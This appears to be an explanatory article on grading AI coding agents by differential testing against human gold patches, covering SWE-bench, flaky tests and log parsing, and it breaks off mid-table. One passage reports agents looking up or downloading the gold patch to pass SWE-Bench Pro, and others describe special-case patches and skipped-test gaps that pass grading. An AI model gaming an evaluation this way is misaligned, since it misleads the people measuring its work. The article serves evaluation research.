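# Differential testing of AI-generated code against gold patches

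## How a human-written fix came to serve as the reference for generated code

Differential testing against a gold patch is a way to decide whether an AI system's change to a software project works. The gold patch is the human-written change that the project accepted for the same task. An evaluator runs the project's tests on two copies of the project, one with the gold patch and one with the AI system's change, and looks for tests that pass with the gold patch but fail with the AI system's change. Benchmarks use a form of this comparison to score coding agents, which are AI systems that read a project, edit its files and run commands on their own. The method draws on two older lines of research, one about testing software without known correct answers and one about programs that repair other programs.

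### Issues, patches and tests

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them, recorded as commits. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue, a numbered ticket on a site such as GitHub. To resolve an issue, a developer writes a patch, which lists the lines to add to and remove from the source files, and submits it as a pull request. If the project's maintainers agree to the change, they merge the pull request, which makes the change part of the project.

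A small real example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, by way of OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). SymPy has a function named `kernS` that turns text into an algebraic expression. A user reported that it crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the function tried to read a variable before giving it a value. The pull request that fixed the bug also added this line to the project's tests:

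`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

A test is a short program that runs some part of the project and checks the result. The check is called an assertion, and here it is the whole line above. The test passes if the two sides are equal and fails if they differ or if `kernS` crashes before it returns anything. This test failed before the fix. A project's tests make up its test suite, which developers rerun after a change to check whether they have broken anything that used to work.

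### The test oracle problem

Somebody who knew algebra wrote the right-hand side of that assertion. A computer could easily run `kernS` on ten thousand other expressions, but a person would have to supply ten thousand right answers before anyone could use those runs to check whether the function was correct. Researchers call this the test oracle problem, where a test oracle is whatever supplies the expected result for a tester to compare with a program's output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) is the classic statement of the problem. She pointed out that some programs are written only because nobody knows the answer, so a tester has nothing to compare their output with.

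Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle *D*, which takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. They compare it with a ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, meaning that everything it accepts is right. It is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything that is right. In patch grading, an unsound oracle produces false acceptances (incorrect patches marked as correct), and an incomplete one produces false rejections (correct patches marked as incorrect). In general no oracle is both sound and complete, and a grader who makes the tests stricter to reduce false acceptances risks more false rejections.

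Testers can work without a written specification in several ways. A crash needs no oracle because it is almost never intended, but checking for crashes catches only the most obvious faults. It would miss a version of `kernS` that returned the wrong expression. Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in another language. The tester gives both versions the same input *x* and accepts the result if *f₁(x) = f₂(x)*. Regression testing uses the project's previous version as the oracle for behavior that should stay the same. When a change alters what the program should do, the old oracle *Dᵢ* no longer suffices, and Barr and colleagues write the new one as *ΔD* where the new requirements apply and *Dᵢ* everywhere else. A bug fix that comes with its own tests fits this scheme fairly well. The new assertion about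 `kernS` corresponds to *ΔD*, and the rest of SymPy's suite corresponds to *Dᵢ*.

### Differential testing

In the 1990s, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation developed a working procedure for testing programs by comparing their results, and William McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) is the standard account. McKeeman's team tested C compilers, which translate C source code into something a machine can run. A generator wrote random C programs, and scripts ran each one through several compilers and compared what the translated programs printed. The scripts discarded a test if every compiler agreed, and kept it as a possible bug if one result differed or if the compiler under test crashed or never finished. Mature compilers rarely disagree, so a machine could run millions of tests and leave only a few for a person to examine. Before anyone read those, further scripts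 cut the generated programs from 500 to 600 lines down to a few, which often took 10,000 or more compilations.

Two C compilers can produce different results and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some results to the compiler writer's choice. McKeeman's system therefore regenerated each disputed program with extra checks for breaches of the standard and discarded the test if a check found one. A difference also did not by itself show which compiler was at fault. Most of the bugs that turned up at Digital were in the compilers the team had brought in for comparison.

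McKeeman also described a use closer to testing generated code against a gold patch. A company replacing an old compiler wants the new one to behave the same way, and differential testing can flag every result that differs from the old compiler's, "correct or not". Engineers at Google later adopted differential testing to compare successive versions of one code base on the same input, as Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*.

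### When one of the two programs is a trusted fix

When two compilers disagree, either could be wrong. When a project with the gold patch disagrees with the same project containing a generated patch, the evaluator initially presumes that the generated patch is wrong, because the maintainers accepted the human change. The evaluator can also get expected results for many inputs that the developer didn't think to test, since the gold version of `kernS` will return something for any expression.

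Evaluators run the two patches instead of comparing their text because working fixes vary too much. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in their code from the developer's patch, some by changing a different place in the program. Comparing behaviour is better, but the reference still has limits because a developer's fix includes incidental choices, such as the wording of an error message, that the issue did not require. A generated patch that makes different choices will differ from the reference without being wrong, so Wu and colleagues treat a discrepancy as a reason to go back to the requirement.

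Davis and Weyuker also wanted the two versions to have separate authors, so that the same mistake would be unlikely to appear in both. But a gold version and a generated version share every line that neither patch touched. A bug in the shared code produces the same wrong output in both versions, so the comparison misses it. This does little harm when the question is only whether the generated change does its job, but agreement with the gold version does not prove that the program as a whole is correct.

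### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in automated program repair, which aims to have software fix bugs without a programmer, ran into the weakness of test-based grading well before coding agents existed. Early systems such as GenProg used a method called generate-and-validate, in which the system edits the faulty program, runs the test suite, and keeps the edit if every test passes or tries another if not. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) describes how researchers for years reported the number of patches that passed all the tests as the number of bugs fixed.

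Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches reported for three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches produced wrong outputs even on the test suite's own inputs, and had passed because of errors in the software that ran the tests. In one set-up, the test results of a patched PHP interpreter were checked partly by running that same interpreter. The overwhelming majority of the reported patches were incorrect. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a deliberately crude system that could only remove functionality from a program. According to the technical report version of *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015), Kali generated at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems, which suggests that their success in passing tests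 had little to do with repair.

This work produced the terms "plausible patch" and "correct patch". A plausible patch passes the tests that the grader runs. A correct patch does what the software's users and developers intend across all the inputs it may meet. Plausibility is relative to a particular test suite *T*, and *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) notes that a plausible patch can still fail a test outside *T*. Complete formal specifications rarely exist, so researchers in this literature usually establish correctness by having a person read the patch and decide. In the SymPy example, a patch that only made `kernS` return the expected expression for the exact input `(2*x)/(x-1)` would pass the new assertion. It would be plausible but would leave the bug in place for every similar expression.

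In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied all the edits that two later repair systems could try and found that plausible but incorrect patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. If a system stopped at the first plausible patch, giving it more edits to choose from could reduce the number of bugs it correctly fixed. Wu and colleagues point out that these ratios are specific to the search tools Long and Rinard studied, so they should not be applied to language models. The distinction between plausible and correct patches still applies, because tests establish only plausibility and any grader that relies on them has to infer correctness.

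### From merged pull request to benchmark task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) brought this kind of grading to language models on a large scale. They noticed that a merged pull request often contains the problem description, accepted solution and tests that a grader needs. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept as candidates the 11,407 that were merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. A script split each candidate by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in the path became the test patch, and all other changes became the gold patch.

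Jimenez and colleagues then ran each candidate's tests twice. They first took the base version, the project as it stood before the pull request, added the test patch and ran the affected test files. Then they added the gold patch and ran the same files again. A test that failed in the first run and passed in the second is a fail-to-pass test, and it shows that the gold patch changed the behaviour in question. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, and it checks that what already worked still works. The researchers dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. They also removed tasks whose first run showed errors typical of a missing name, since an agent can hardly guess what the developer called a new function. After these filters, 2,294 tasks remained.

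| Part of a task | Where it comes from | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | The repository just before the pull request | Yes |
| Problem statement | The text of the issue | Yes |
| Gold patch | The pull request's changes outside the test files | No |
| Test patch | The pull request's changes to the test files | No |
| Lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | The two runs, without and with the gold patch | No |

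The agent edits the base version and submits a generated patch. The evaluation software, called the harness, applies the test patch and the generated patch to a fresh copy of the base version, runs the tests and reads their results. It counts the task as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. The resolution rate is the share of tasks resolved. When the benchmark appeared, the best model in the main experiment, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

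Jimenez and colleagues stored the gold patch's test results when they built SWE-bench, so grading does not require running it again. The expected values come from the developers' assertions, and the gold patch determines which assertions count, since the harness ignores any test that fails with that patch applied. SWE-bench therefore compares the generated patch with the gold patch only by which tests pass or fail, and it misses any difference in output that no assertion checks. Often only a few tests check the fix itself. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

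In the older repair experiments, GenProg searched using the same tests that graded its patches and could keep trying until they passed. SWE-bench improves on this by withholding the tests that came with the gold patch. An agent can run any tests already in the base version, but it cannot fit its answer directly to the withheld ones.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Some of the tasks were nearly impossible because their issues were too vague to act on or their tests required unstated details. In 2024 OpenAI, working with the creators of SWE-bench, had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: an issue that left the problem underspecified, and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one reviewer removed the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for the first fault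 and 61.1% for the second, and with other problems included, the review removed 68.3%. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the others at random.

Reviewers in this process rated the `kernS` task 0 for both faults, but the special-case patch described earlier would still pass the task's new test. They scored the tests on whether valid solutions would fail, and had only a free-text field for reporting tests that invalid solutions could pass, so the selection mainly filtered out tests that reject valid solutions.

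For about eighteen months, developers of new models routinely reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best of which reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 because an audit had found many faulty tests among the tasks that its models kept failing, and because leading models could reproduce some gold patches or task descriptions from memory (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

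OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. The benchmark, presented in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. Its gold patches average 107 lines across four files. Scale AI made each task from two consecutive commits and separated the test patch from the gold patch much as in SWE-bench. It also had people write out the requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of functions and classes.

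Agents could find the gold patch even when it was left out of the prompt. When the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, ran SWE-Bench Pro, it found that agents with command-line access could look up the human fix in the repository's history or download it from GitHub. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the organisation's engineers replaced the history with a single commit and blocked GitHub's addresses, but they warn that stronger models may find other routes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

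## Counting the tests that a generated patch newly fails

SWE-bench's harness compares individual test results to label each generated patch as resolved or not resolved. An evaluator who keeps the full comparison can also see how many tests the patch fails, which ones, and whether the failures share a cause.

### Running the same tests under both patches

The evaluator restores the project to its base version and then applies the official test changes. Some older tests may assert the behaviour that the fix was meant to change. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for test-writing built on SWE-bench's tasks, reports that gold patches turn an average of 1.5 existing tests from passing to failing. Developers who change behaviour on purpose usually update such tests in the same pull request. Without those updates, the evaluator would test both patches against outdated expectations.

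Next, the evaluator makes two copies of the project and applies the gold patch to one and the generated patch to the other. Both copies need the same installed libraries and test files, so the evaluator restores any official test that the agent edited. The evaluator then runs the same test command on both copies and matches the results by test name.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, applied this procedure to patches that three coding agents had produced and SWE-bench Verified had accepted. They flagged a generated patch if at least one test passed with the gold patch but failed with the generated one. They reran those tests 20 times with the gold patch to exclude flaky ones, which can pass or fail on unchanged code. They also set aside patches whose only failures concerned coding conventions, such as trailing spaces.

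If *T* is the set of tests that the evaluator ran, the newly failed tests are

*N* = { *t* ∈ *T* : *t* passes with the gold patch and fails with the generated patch }

and the count is |*N*|, the number of tests in that set. Tests that fail with both patches stay out of it, because the accepted fix fails them too. Tests that fail only with the gold patch also stay out, so they cannot offset the generated patch's failures.

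### Adding a run on the base version

Two runs, one with each patch, show whether the patches differ on a test but not how the project behaved before either was applied. A third run, with the official test changes but neither patch, provides that baseline. Each test then has three pass-or-fail results, which can combine in eight ways.

| Base version | Gold patch | Generated patch | Usual meaning | Newly failed? |
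|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Both patches kept existing behaviour | No |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Regression: the generated patch broke something that worked | Yes |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Both patches produce the behaviour that the fix was meant to add | No |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The generated patch did not fix the issue, or fixed only part of it | Yes |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Only the gold patch changed this behaviour, on purpose or by accident | No |
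| Pass | Fail | Fail | Both patches changed this behaviour | No |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Only the generated patch made the test pass, perhaps by fixing another bug | No |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Neither patch helped; the cause may be an old bug or a faulty set-up | No |

In the SymPy task, an empty patch would put the new `kernS` assertion in the fail, pass, fail row. A patch that handled only the exact text in the bug report would put it in the fail, pass, pass row, as would every genuine fix.

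SWE-bench gives no credit in the four rows where the test fails with the gold patch. A test that fails before and after the gold patch but passes with the generated one is "extra credit" and does not count toward the score, according to *Harness API*, the documentation of SWE-bench's grading code. An agent also gets no credit for avoiding a regression that the human developer introduced.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists

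Every newly failed test is on one of SWE-bench's two lists, because together they contain every test that passes with the gold patch. This gives a simple identity:

|*N*| = fail-to-pass tests that the generated patch fails + pass-to-pass tests that it fails

SWE-bench requires every test on both lists to pass, so it requires |*N*| = 0 for the test files it runs. Jimenez and colleagues also stored the fail-to-fail and pass-to-fail tests in two other lists, which SWE-bench doesn't use for grading.

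*StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, points out that these labels describe a test relative to a particular pair of versions. For example, the `kernS` assertion is a fail-to-pass test for the pull request that fixed the crash, but it is a pass-to-pass test for a later SymPy task whose gold patch leaves `kernS` working.

Saving the lists halves the work of each grading run, but the gold patch's saved results can become outdated. If an outside service that some tests depend on has since shut down, those tests would fail with either patch, yet the harness would count the failures against the generated one. *SWT-Bench* found 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks in which the gold patch could not run without errors or did not reliably pass its own tests. An evaluator who reruns the gold patch alongside the generated patch can see that many of these failures occur with both.

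### A worked example

Suppose a project has 1,000 tests. The gold patch fails 15 of them, the generated patch fails 21, and 12 fail with both.

| | Pass with generated patch | Fail with generated patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with gold patch | 976 | 9 | 985 |
| Fail with gold patch | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 979 | 21 | 1,000 |

To count the new failures, an evaluator has to compare the two patches' results test by test. The generated patch newly fails nine tests, but subtracting the failure totals gives only 21 − 15 = 6, because three tests fail only with the gold patch and each cancels one of the nine. If nine tests had failed only with the gold patch, the difference would have been zero and the evaluator would have seen no problem.

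The base run shows that two of the nine are fail-to-pass tests, so the generated patch has not fully fixed the issue. How far it fell short depends on how many fail-to-pass tests there are. If there are only those two, the patch passes none, and if there are ten, it passes eight.

The other seven are regressions, and five of them come from one test file. Python has to load a test file before it can run any test inside it. If the generated patch deleted a function that this file imports in its first line, loading fails and none of the five tests runs. Putting the function back might repair all five. The two remaining regressions may have separate causes or a common one. If the five tests share one cause and each of the other four failed for a single reason, the nine newly failed tests come from at most five faults.

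*SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a system for building benchmark tasks automatically, reports a similar case from the Python library attrs. The gold patch added a function called `to_bool`, which the updated test file imports by name. Before the patch, the import failed and no tests ran. Afterwards, all 21 tests passed. A generated patch that differed only in the function's name would newly fail all 21.

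### Any failure, the count or the proportion

SWE-bench rejects a patch that newly fails even one test, and Wang and colleagues did the same after excluding flaky and convention-only failures. The patch in the worked example is rejected just as it would be if it failed one test or all 985. This rule makes sense for deciding whether to merge a change, since one broken test can be reason enough to send it back, but it is less useful for working out what an agent gets wrong.

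Jimenez and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail by sorting patches into six outcomes. In one experiment, they gave Claude 2 the files that each gold patch edited, and 1,078 of the patches it generated applied successfully.

| Outcome | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Claude 2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | All | All | 110 |
| Breaking resolved | All | Not all | 26 |
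| Partially resolved | Some | All | 15 |
| Work in progress | Some | Not all | 20 |
| No-op | None | All | 471 |
| Regression | None | Not all | 436 |

Claude 2 dates from 2023, so these numbers don't indicate how current agents perform. They do show that "not resolved" can cover very different outcomes. Nearly half of the unresolved patches left the tested behaviour unchanged, and most of the rest broke something without passing any test of the fix. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether a patch reproduces the fix and whether it preserves everything else. In the worked example, that means reporting two failures of the first kind and seven of the second.

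The evaluator could also report newly failed tests as a proportion of the tests that pass with the gold patch. Nine out of 985 is 0.9%, which sounds mild for a patch that does not fully fix the issue and has broken other things. The proportion depends heavily on how many unrelated tests the project has. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a ByteDance benchmark in seven programming languages, an average of about 19 tests per task pass after the fix in fmt, a C++ library for formatting text, and about 5,840 in Material UI, a library of web interface components. One newly failed test is therefore about 5% of the total in fmt and 0.02% in Material UI.

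Neither the count nor the proportion measures severity. Developers may write fifty tests for a function that is easy to test and one for a function that saves users' files. A reworded error message could then cause more test failures than a fault that destroys data. To judge severity, an evaluator has to group the failures by cause and consider how each cause would affect users.

The test runner's error output is a good starting point for grouping the failures. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) presents a test-writing agent that runs each new test on the project before and after a change. For each run, the agent's checking tool reports whether the test compiled, whether it passed, and what the runner printed. In the worked example, an evaluator could use this information to quickly separate the five failures that repeat one import error from the four that reached an assertion and got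 the wrong value.

### Regression figures in recent benchmarks

Benchmark leaderboards generally rank agents by resolution rate, but several papers from 2026 report regressions separately. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, tested a tool that tells an agent which tests its changes might affect. They ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Without the tool, the agent's patches failed 562 of 9,245 pass-to-pass tests (6.08%). With it, they failed 155 of 8,536 (1.82%).

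The improvement disappears when measured by patches instead of tests. Without the tool, 26 of 86 patches failed at least one pass-to-pass test, and with it 25 of 74 did. Alonso and colleagues prefer the test-level figure because it separates a patch that breaks one test from a patch that breaks a hundred. But two tasks in their list of the worst cases account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. On one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the patch made without the tool failed all 322 pass-to-pass tests, while the patch made with it failed 12. On another Astropy task, the patch made without the tool failed all 80, and the agent with the tool submitted no patch. When a patch fails every test on its list, the cause is probably a single fault that stops the code from loading. The 70% reduction is therefore weak evidence that the tool makes regressions less frequent.

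*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) reports regressions by patch. Agents in this benchmark extend or restructure a library for computing with large arrays of numbers, and the harness rejects a patch if any test in the resulting project fails. There is no gold patch, so a regression here is a failure in a test that the project already had. Claude Opus 4.7 broke existing tests in 16% of its attempts, down from 27% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of failed attempts that had regressions ranged from 44.1% for one agent to 65.4% for another.

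A third approach scores the net change in passing tests. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, have agents develop a project over as many as 20 rounds towards a version that its human developers reached, on average, 233 days later. After each round they compute

score = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) ÷ (tests passing in the target version − tests passing at the start)

If fewer tests pass than at the start, the formula divides by the starting number instead, which puts the score between −1 and 0. The formula suits gradual work because an agent can earn credit before every test passes. But it compares only totals, so new passes can offset new failures. Suppose the base version in the worked example passes 975 tests. The generated patch would score (979 − 975) ÷ (985 − 975) = 0.4, a moderate success, even though it broke seven tests that had passed.

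Chen and colleagues also track regressions separately, because the damage compounds over successive rounds. Most of the 20 models they tested avoided regressions throughout the process in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. The researchers also distinguish how often regressions happen from how much of the test suite each one affects. Over successive rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11. Those are slim majorities, so the trend is uncertain, but the two measures don't always move together.

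When an agent makes a long sequence of changes to a project, an evaluator also has to extend the pass-to-pass list after every accepted change. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a chain of requests on the same project. Regressions were the most common first failure in a chain for every model, accounting for 37% to 55% of first failures. In 1,251 of the 1,329 regressions across all failures, the agent broke a test that the benchmark was protecting. In 1,111 of those 1,251 cases, the broken tests came from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had damaged behaviour it had added itself.

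### Missing, skipped and errored tests

Some tests neither pass nor fail. A test errors if it crashes outside its assertions, for example while preparing its data. Developers can also set a test to be skipped, often because an optional library is absent. And a test can be missing from the results because its file did not load or the run stopped early.

In the worked example, the five tests in the file that cannot load have no individual results with the generated patch. If the evaluator compared only tests with a result in both runs, it would drop all five, and the number of newly failed tests would fall from nine to four. A patch that prevents a whole test file from loading could then have a lower count than one that makes only some of the tests in that file fail.

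Jimenez and colleagues avoided this by counting a test as failed if it was missing or had any result other than a pass. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which presents a benchmark of newer issues, likewise counts errored tests as failing when it builds its fail-to-pass lists. The current SWE-bench harness has more detailed rules, which work as follows for most projects.

| Result with the generated patch | On the fail-to-pass list | On the pass-to-pass list |
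|---|---|---|
| Passed | Success | Success |
| Failed, but developers had marked it as an expected failure | Success | Success |
| Skipped | Failure | Success |
| Failed, errored or missing | Failure | Failure |

According to a comment in the code, the strict rule on skipped fail-to-pass tests prevents a patch that makes all of them skip from counting as fully resolved. The rule for pass-to-pass tests is looser and leaves a small gap. If a generated patch disabled an optional part of a project, the tests for that part might skip, and the harness would record no regression. For six JavaScript projects, including Chart.js and ESLint, the harness uses a different mode that counts only explicit failures against the patch. A missing test passes in that mode, so the harness also checks for signs that the test suite ran.

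Missing results cause a different problem on the base version. In a compiled language such as Rust, a test file that calls a function that doesn't exist yet will not compile, so neither its old tests nor its new ones produce results. *Multi-SWE-bench* therefore records missing and skipped tests separately. Its two tasks from Serde, a Rust library for converting data between formats, are an extreme case. No test passed or failed with only the test patch applied, and an average of 294.5 tests passed after the gold patch. If a harness treats missing tests as failures, it will put all of these on the fail-to-pass list, although many probably check behaviour that already worked. A regression in one of those tests would then look like a failure to fix the issue. The total number of newly failed tests would stay the same, because the count uses only the runs with the generated and gold patches.

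### What zero newly failed tests establishes

A count of zero means the generated patch passed every test that the gold patch passed. If those tests include a fail-to-pass test, the generated patch also changed the project's behaviour as that test requires.

Without a fail-to-pass test, a count of zero newly failing tests is not evidence that a patch resolves the issue, because an empty patch would also score zero. *StatePortal* examines repairs where developers fixed a real defect but the project's tests pass both with and without the fix. SWE-bench avoids this problem by requiring a fail-to-pass test for every task. In *TensorBench*, the agent that writes a new feature also writes its tests, so Yan and Kjolstad do not treat a pass as evidence that the feature is complete.

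Even with good fail-to-pass tests, a count of zero shows only that the patch is plausible. Wu and colleagues note that a test can run a changed line without checking the behaviour that the line affects, so line coverage does not establish that the patch is correct.

Tests that fail with both patches also can't reveal new breakage. The worked example has 12 such tests, and their failures may have nothing to do with the issue. But if the generated patch also broke the code they exercise, they would still fail and the count would not change.

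## Flaky tests, environments and log parsing

A newly failed test is evidence against a generated patch only if the patch caused the failure. The test could also have failed because the second run had less memory or a newer version of a library, because it fails intermittently on any code, or because the harness parsed the output incorrectly.

### Keeping everything but the patch the same

Most harnesses run each task in a container, an isolated environment that holds the project and its own system files and libraries. Containers started from the same saved image begin with identical files, but rebuilding the image can change those files because the build may download newer packages. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran the tests for 1,929 evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and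 tries each version on SWE-bench Verified. When they switched to rebuilt images, 16 verdicts changed (0.83%). In eight of those cases the test runner also behaved differently or did not finish the suite, but the researchers did not isolate the causes. An evaluator can avoid the problem by selecting the image by its digest, an identifier computed from its exact contents.

Some projects also download libraries or contact websites while their tests run, so a task can change after its release even if the image does not. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists this drift among the defects that agent benchmarks accumulate. Cutting off the network stops the drift but breaks some tests. In the reruns by Ding and colleagues, which had no network access, nine verdicts changed because two tasks from Sphinx, a documentation generator, have tests that fetch a web page.

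Benchmark builders can store libraries in advance, but they then have to choose which versions to store. Ding and colleagues tested a store built from the gold patch's dependencies on 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, chosen because their gold patches changed a library's version. All 11 gold patches passed. Of 15 generated patches that had passed the ordinary grading, six failed with this store, and all six passed once the researchers supplied the versions those patches required. Because the tasks were hand-picked, the result can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but it shows that an environment can be identical for both patches but suit only one.

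Test order matters because some tests leave behind files or settings that later tests depend on. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) examined 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects and found that order dependence causes a much larger share of flakiness in Python than in Java. Running the same command in the same order on both copies usually controls for this. But if the generated patch stops one test file from loading, a later test that depends on files or settings from it may also fail. Test runners that divide the work among parallel processes can also change the order between runs, so an evaluator may need to fix the number of processes or use only one.

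Time limits and hardware can turn a slow test into a failed one. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) reports that nearly half of the flaky tests were sensitive to processor, memory, disk and network resources when tests were run 300 times on 16 configurations. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, gave every SWE-Bench Pro task the same 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 6,000 seconds. If equal limits are tight, a correct patch that runs slightly slower than the gold patch could still time out. Terminal-Bench set limits for version 4.0 of its benchmark of command-line tasks by first running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing limits that left the scores unaffected.

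Reducing the harness's workload also helps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a harness that ran every test in a Go repository when it needed only a few. Restricting it to the relevant packages on 253 tasks removed timeouts and out-of-memory failures. On some Python tasks, the test runner had started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crashed with the message "no tests ran".

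### The arithmetic of flaky tests

Even in a fixed environment, a flaky test may fail because of timing, for instance, or random numbers. Suppose a suite has *k* flaky tests and each fails independently with probability *p* on any run. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 20 tests each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails in a given run is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A harness that rejects a patch for any new failure would therefore reject almost one correct patch in five. Flaky failures are often not independent, since a network outage can hit every test that uses the network at once. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than the formula gives, but when one test fails, others are more likely to fail with it.

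Flaky tests can also corrupt a benchmark's saved test lists. A test that fails 5% of the time has about a 4.8% chance (0.05 × 0.95) of failing on the base version and then passing with the gold patch. The benchmark would record it as a fail-to-pass test even though the gold patch didn't affect it, and an empty patch would pass it 95% of the time.

The usual remedy is to rerun tests and discard any whose result changes. Wang and colleagues filter tests by running them 20 times with the gold patch. This catches most tests that fail often, but a test that fails 5% of the time still has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing all 20 runs.

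| How often the test fails | Chance that it passes 20 runs in a row | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

No practical number of runs will catch every flaky test. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 executions and still warns that it could have missed rare ones. A test that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has about a 37% chance of passing all 10,000.

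Rerunning the generated patch is a more efficient way to detect flakiness than rerunning the gold patch, because a test that failed by chance will probably pass next time. If a test fails 5% of the time, a single rerun with the generated patch exposes the flakiness with probability 95%, while twenty reruns with the gold patch expose it with probability 64%.

A patch that passes on the second try may still have introduced an intermittent bug. If the bug makes a test fail on half of all runs and the harness accepts any pass in three attempts, the harness will accept the patch with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. It is safer to run the test equally often with the generated and gold patches and compare the failure rates. Ten failures in 20 runs with the generated patch and none in 20 with the gold patch would be strong evidence that the generated patch causes the failures.

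### Flakiness measured in coding benchmarks

Flakiness was rare in the Darwin Gödel Machine archive. Ding and colleagues ran each of the 1,929 evaluations three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two evaluations, both on the same Sphinx task, gave different verdicts across the first three runs. They were also the only two whose majority verdict changed when the tests had less processing power. Three runs would usually miss a test that fails 5% of the time, but if such tests were common, more than two cases should have appeared in a sample this large.

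The result may not carry over to other projects. Of the 1,929 evaluations, 1,399 came from Django, a web framework, and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy. In a separate experiment by the same researchers on SWE-Bench Pro, a gold patch for Teleport, a server access control system, failed one of three runs with a crash that also appeared in two runs of generated patches. The researchers had required every run of a gold patch to pass, so they declared the whole experiment inconclusive.

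Differences between environments affected more verdicts than flakiness did. In 23 evaluations, all six reruns agreed with each other and contradicted the archived verdict. Nine were the Sphinx cases that needed a network, and seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The other seven were all on one Django task, where the disagreement had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine. Repeating a test on one machine would not have revealed any of these problems, because the wrong result was stable, whether it was the archived verdict or the rerun.

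Flaky tests also explain a small part of the variation in an agent's score from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Since the same patch rarely changed verdict in Ding and colleagues' reruns, most of that spread probably comes from agents writing different patches each time.

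### How a log parser misreads results

Test runners print their results for people to read. A harness needs a verdict for each test, so it passes the printed log through a parser, which in SWE-bench is a short set of text-matching rules for each repository. Suppose an invented date library has four tests, and a generated patch produces this log:

```
test_year (dates.ParseTests) ... ok
test_leap_day (dates.ParseTests)
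Regression test ... FAIL
test_week (dates.ParseTests)
Regression test ... ok
test_month (dates.ParseTests) ... loading month names
ok
```

The developers gave two of the tests a description, which the runner prints on a second line. The generated patch also prints a message while `test_month` runs. A simple parser might look for lines that end in "... ok" or "... FAIL", take the text before that as the test's name, and keep the latest result for each name.

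| Test | What happened | What the parser recorded |
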